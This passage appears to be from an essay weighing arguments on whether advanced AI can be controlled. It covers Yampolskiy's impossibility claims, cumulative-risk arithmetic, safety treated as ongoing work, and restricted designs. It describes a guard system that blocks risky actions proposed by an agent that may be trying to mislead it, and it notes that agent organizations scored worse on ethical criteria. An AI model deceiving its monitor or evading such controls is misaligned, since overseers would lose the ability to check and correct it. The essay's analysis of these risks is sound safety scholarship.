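The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy draws the most pessimistic conclusion from results like these. He and Mario Brcic survey many of them in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) and sort them into five groups by how they work: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. They acknowledge that some of the theorems are too specific, or rest on hidden assumptions that limit their use. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) also draws on the theorems about populations.

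*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs an argument from an interview with Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of a superintelligent machine to perpetual motion. The machine's builders would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keep it bug-free for a hundred years or more while it changes itself and people attack it. Nobody has ever done this with complex software, and there would be no chance to try again after a mistake that destroyed humanity.

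The strongest part of the argument is that small risks add up. If the chance of an irreversible disaster is 1 per cent each year, the chance of one within a hundred years is about 63 per cent. But this assumes that the risk never falls. If it halved every year, the total would stay below 2 per cent forever. Lasting safety therefore requires the risk to keep falling fast enough, but the risk never has to reach zero.

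The comparison with perpetual motion is weaker. The laws of thermodynamics rule out every perpetual motion machine, and physicists have tested those laws in many ways. No comparable law covers every way of controlling an AI system. No one has found complex software without bugs, but that is a null result about past software, and many bugs do no serious harm. The theorems in the survey do not provide such a law either, because each rules out a particular guarantee under its own assumptions.

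That does not show that advanced AI will be controllable either. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that experts disagree widely about loss of control. Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention.

### Safety as continuing work

Großmann agrees that general guarantees are unattainable, but argues that AI safety is a continuing task and that waiting for a final solution could delay measures society needs now. Even a correct definition of good behaviour may not stay correct, because people's values change and AI systems may help to change them.

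He also argues that aligned systems do not necessarily form an aligned group. In one study he cites, researchers built organizations of AI agents from models trained to follow a written set of principles. The organizations achieved business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that no study has shown that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. He therefore wants developers and institutions to monitor the effects of AI continuously and prepare to respond together, for example if AI agents flood a public office with applications.

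Großmann considers the objection that approximate alignment may be good enough. He replies that even rare failures can add up when millions of people use a system, or spread when agents copy one another. This is a good reason not to rely on a single test before release.

A more serious objection is that continuing work helps only if people notice failures in time and survive them. Engineers made aircraft safer partly by investigating crashes, but nobody could investigate a disaster that ended human control. Großmann answers that nobody can identify all catastrophic risks in advance. That supports making society more resilient, but developers still need strong evidence of safety before building a system that could cause such a disaster.

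### Restricting what the system can do

Another response is to use the theorems to guide design. If no method can check every program, engineers can keep to a class of programs that they can check. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers should limit the available policies, limit how hard a system optimizes its reward, or use methods that do not rely on maximizing a reward.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes one such design, which combines an AI agent with a second system that does not pursue goals of its own. The second system estimates how likely each proposed action is to break the safety rules and blocks those that seem too risky. The agent can then be powerful without controlling which of its actions are carried out. But the second system still needs rules that describe harm well enough, and it has to judge proposals from an agent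 that may be trying to mislead it.

The main objection to restricted systems is that people may not choose them. Mattsson and colleagues point out that competition discourages companies from making their systems less useful to honest customers. A restricted system can also become part of an unrestricted one, for example if a customer connects a program that only answers questions to another that carries out whatever the first suggests. A proof about the first program would not cover what the combination does.
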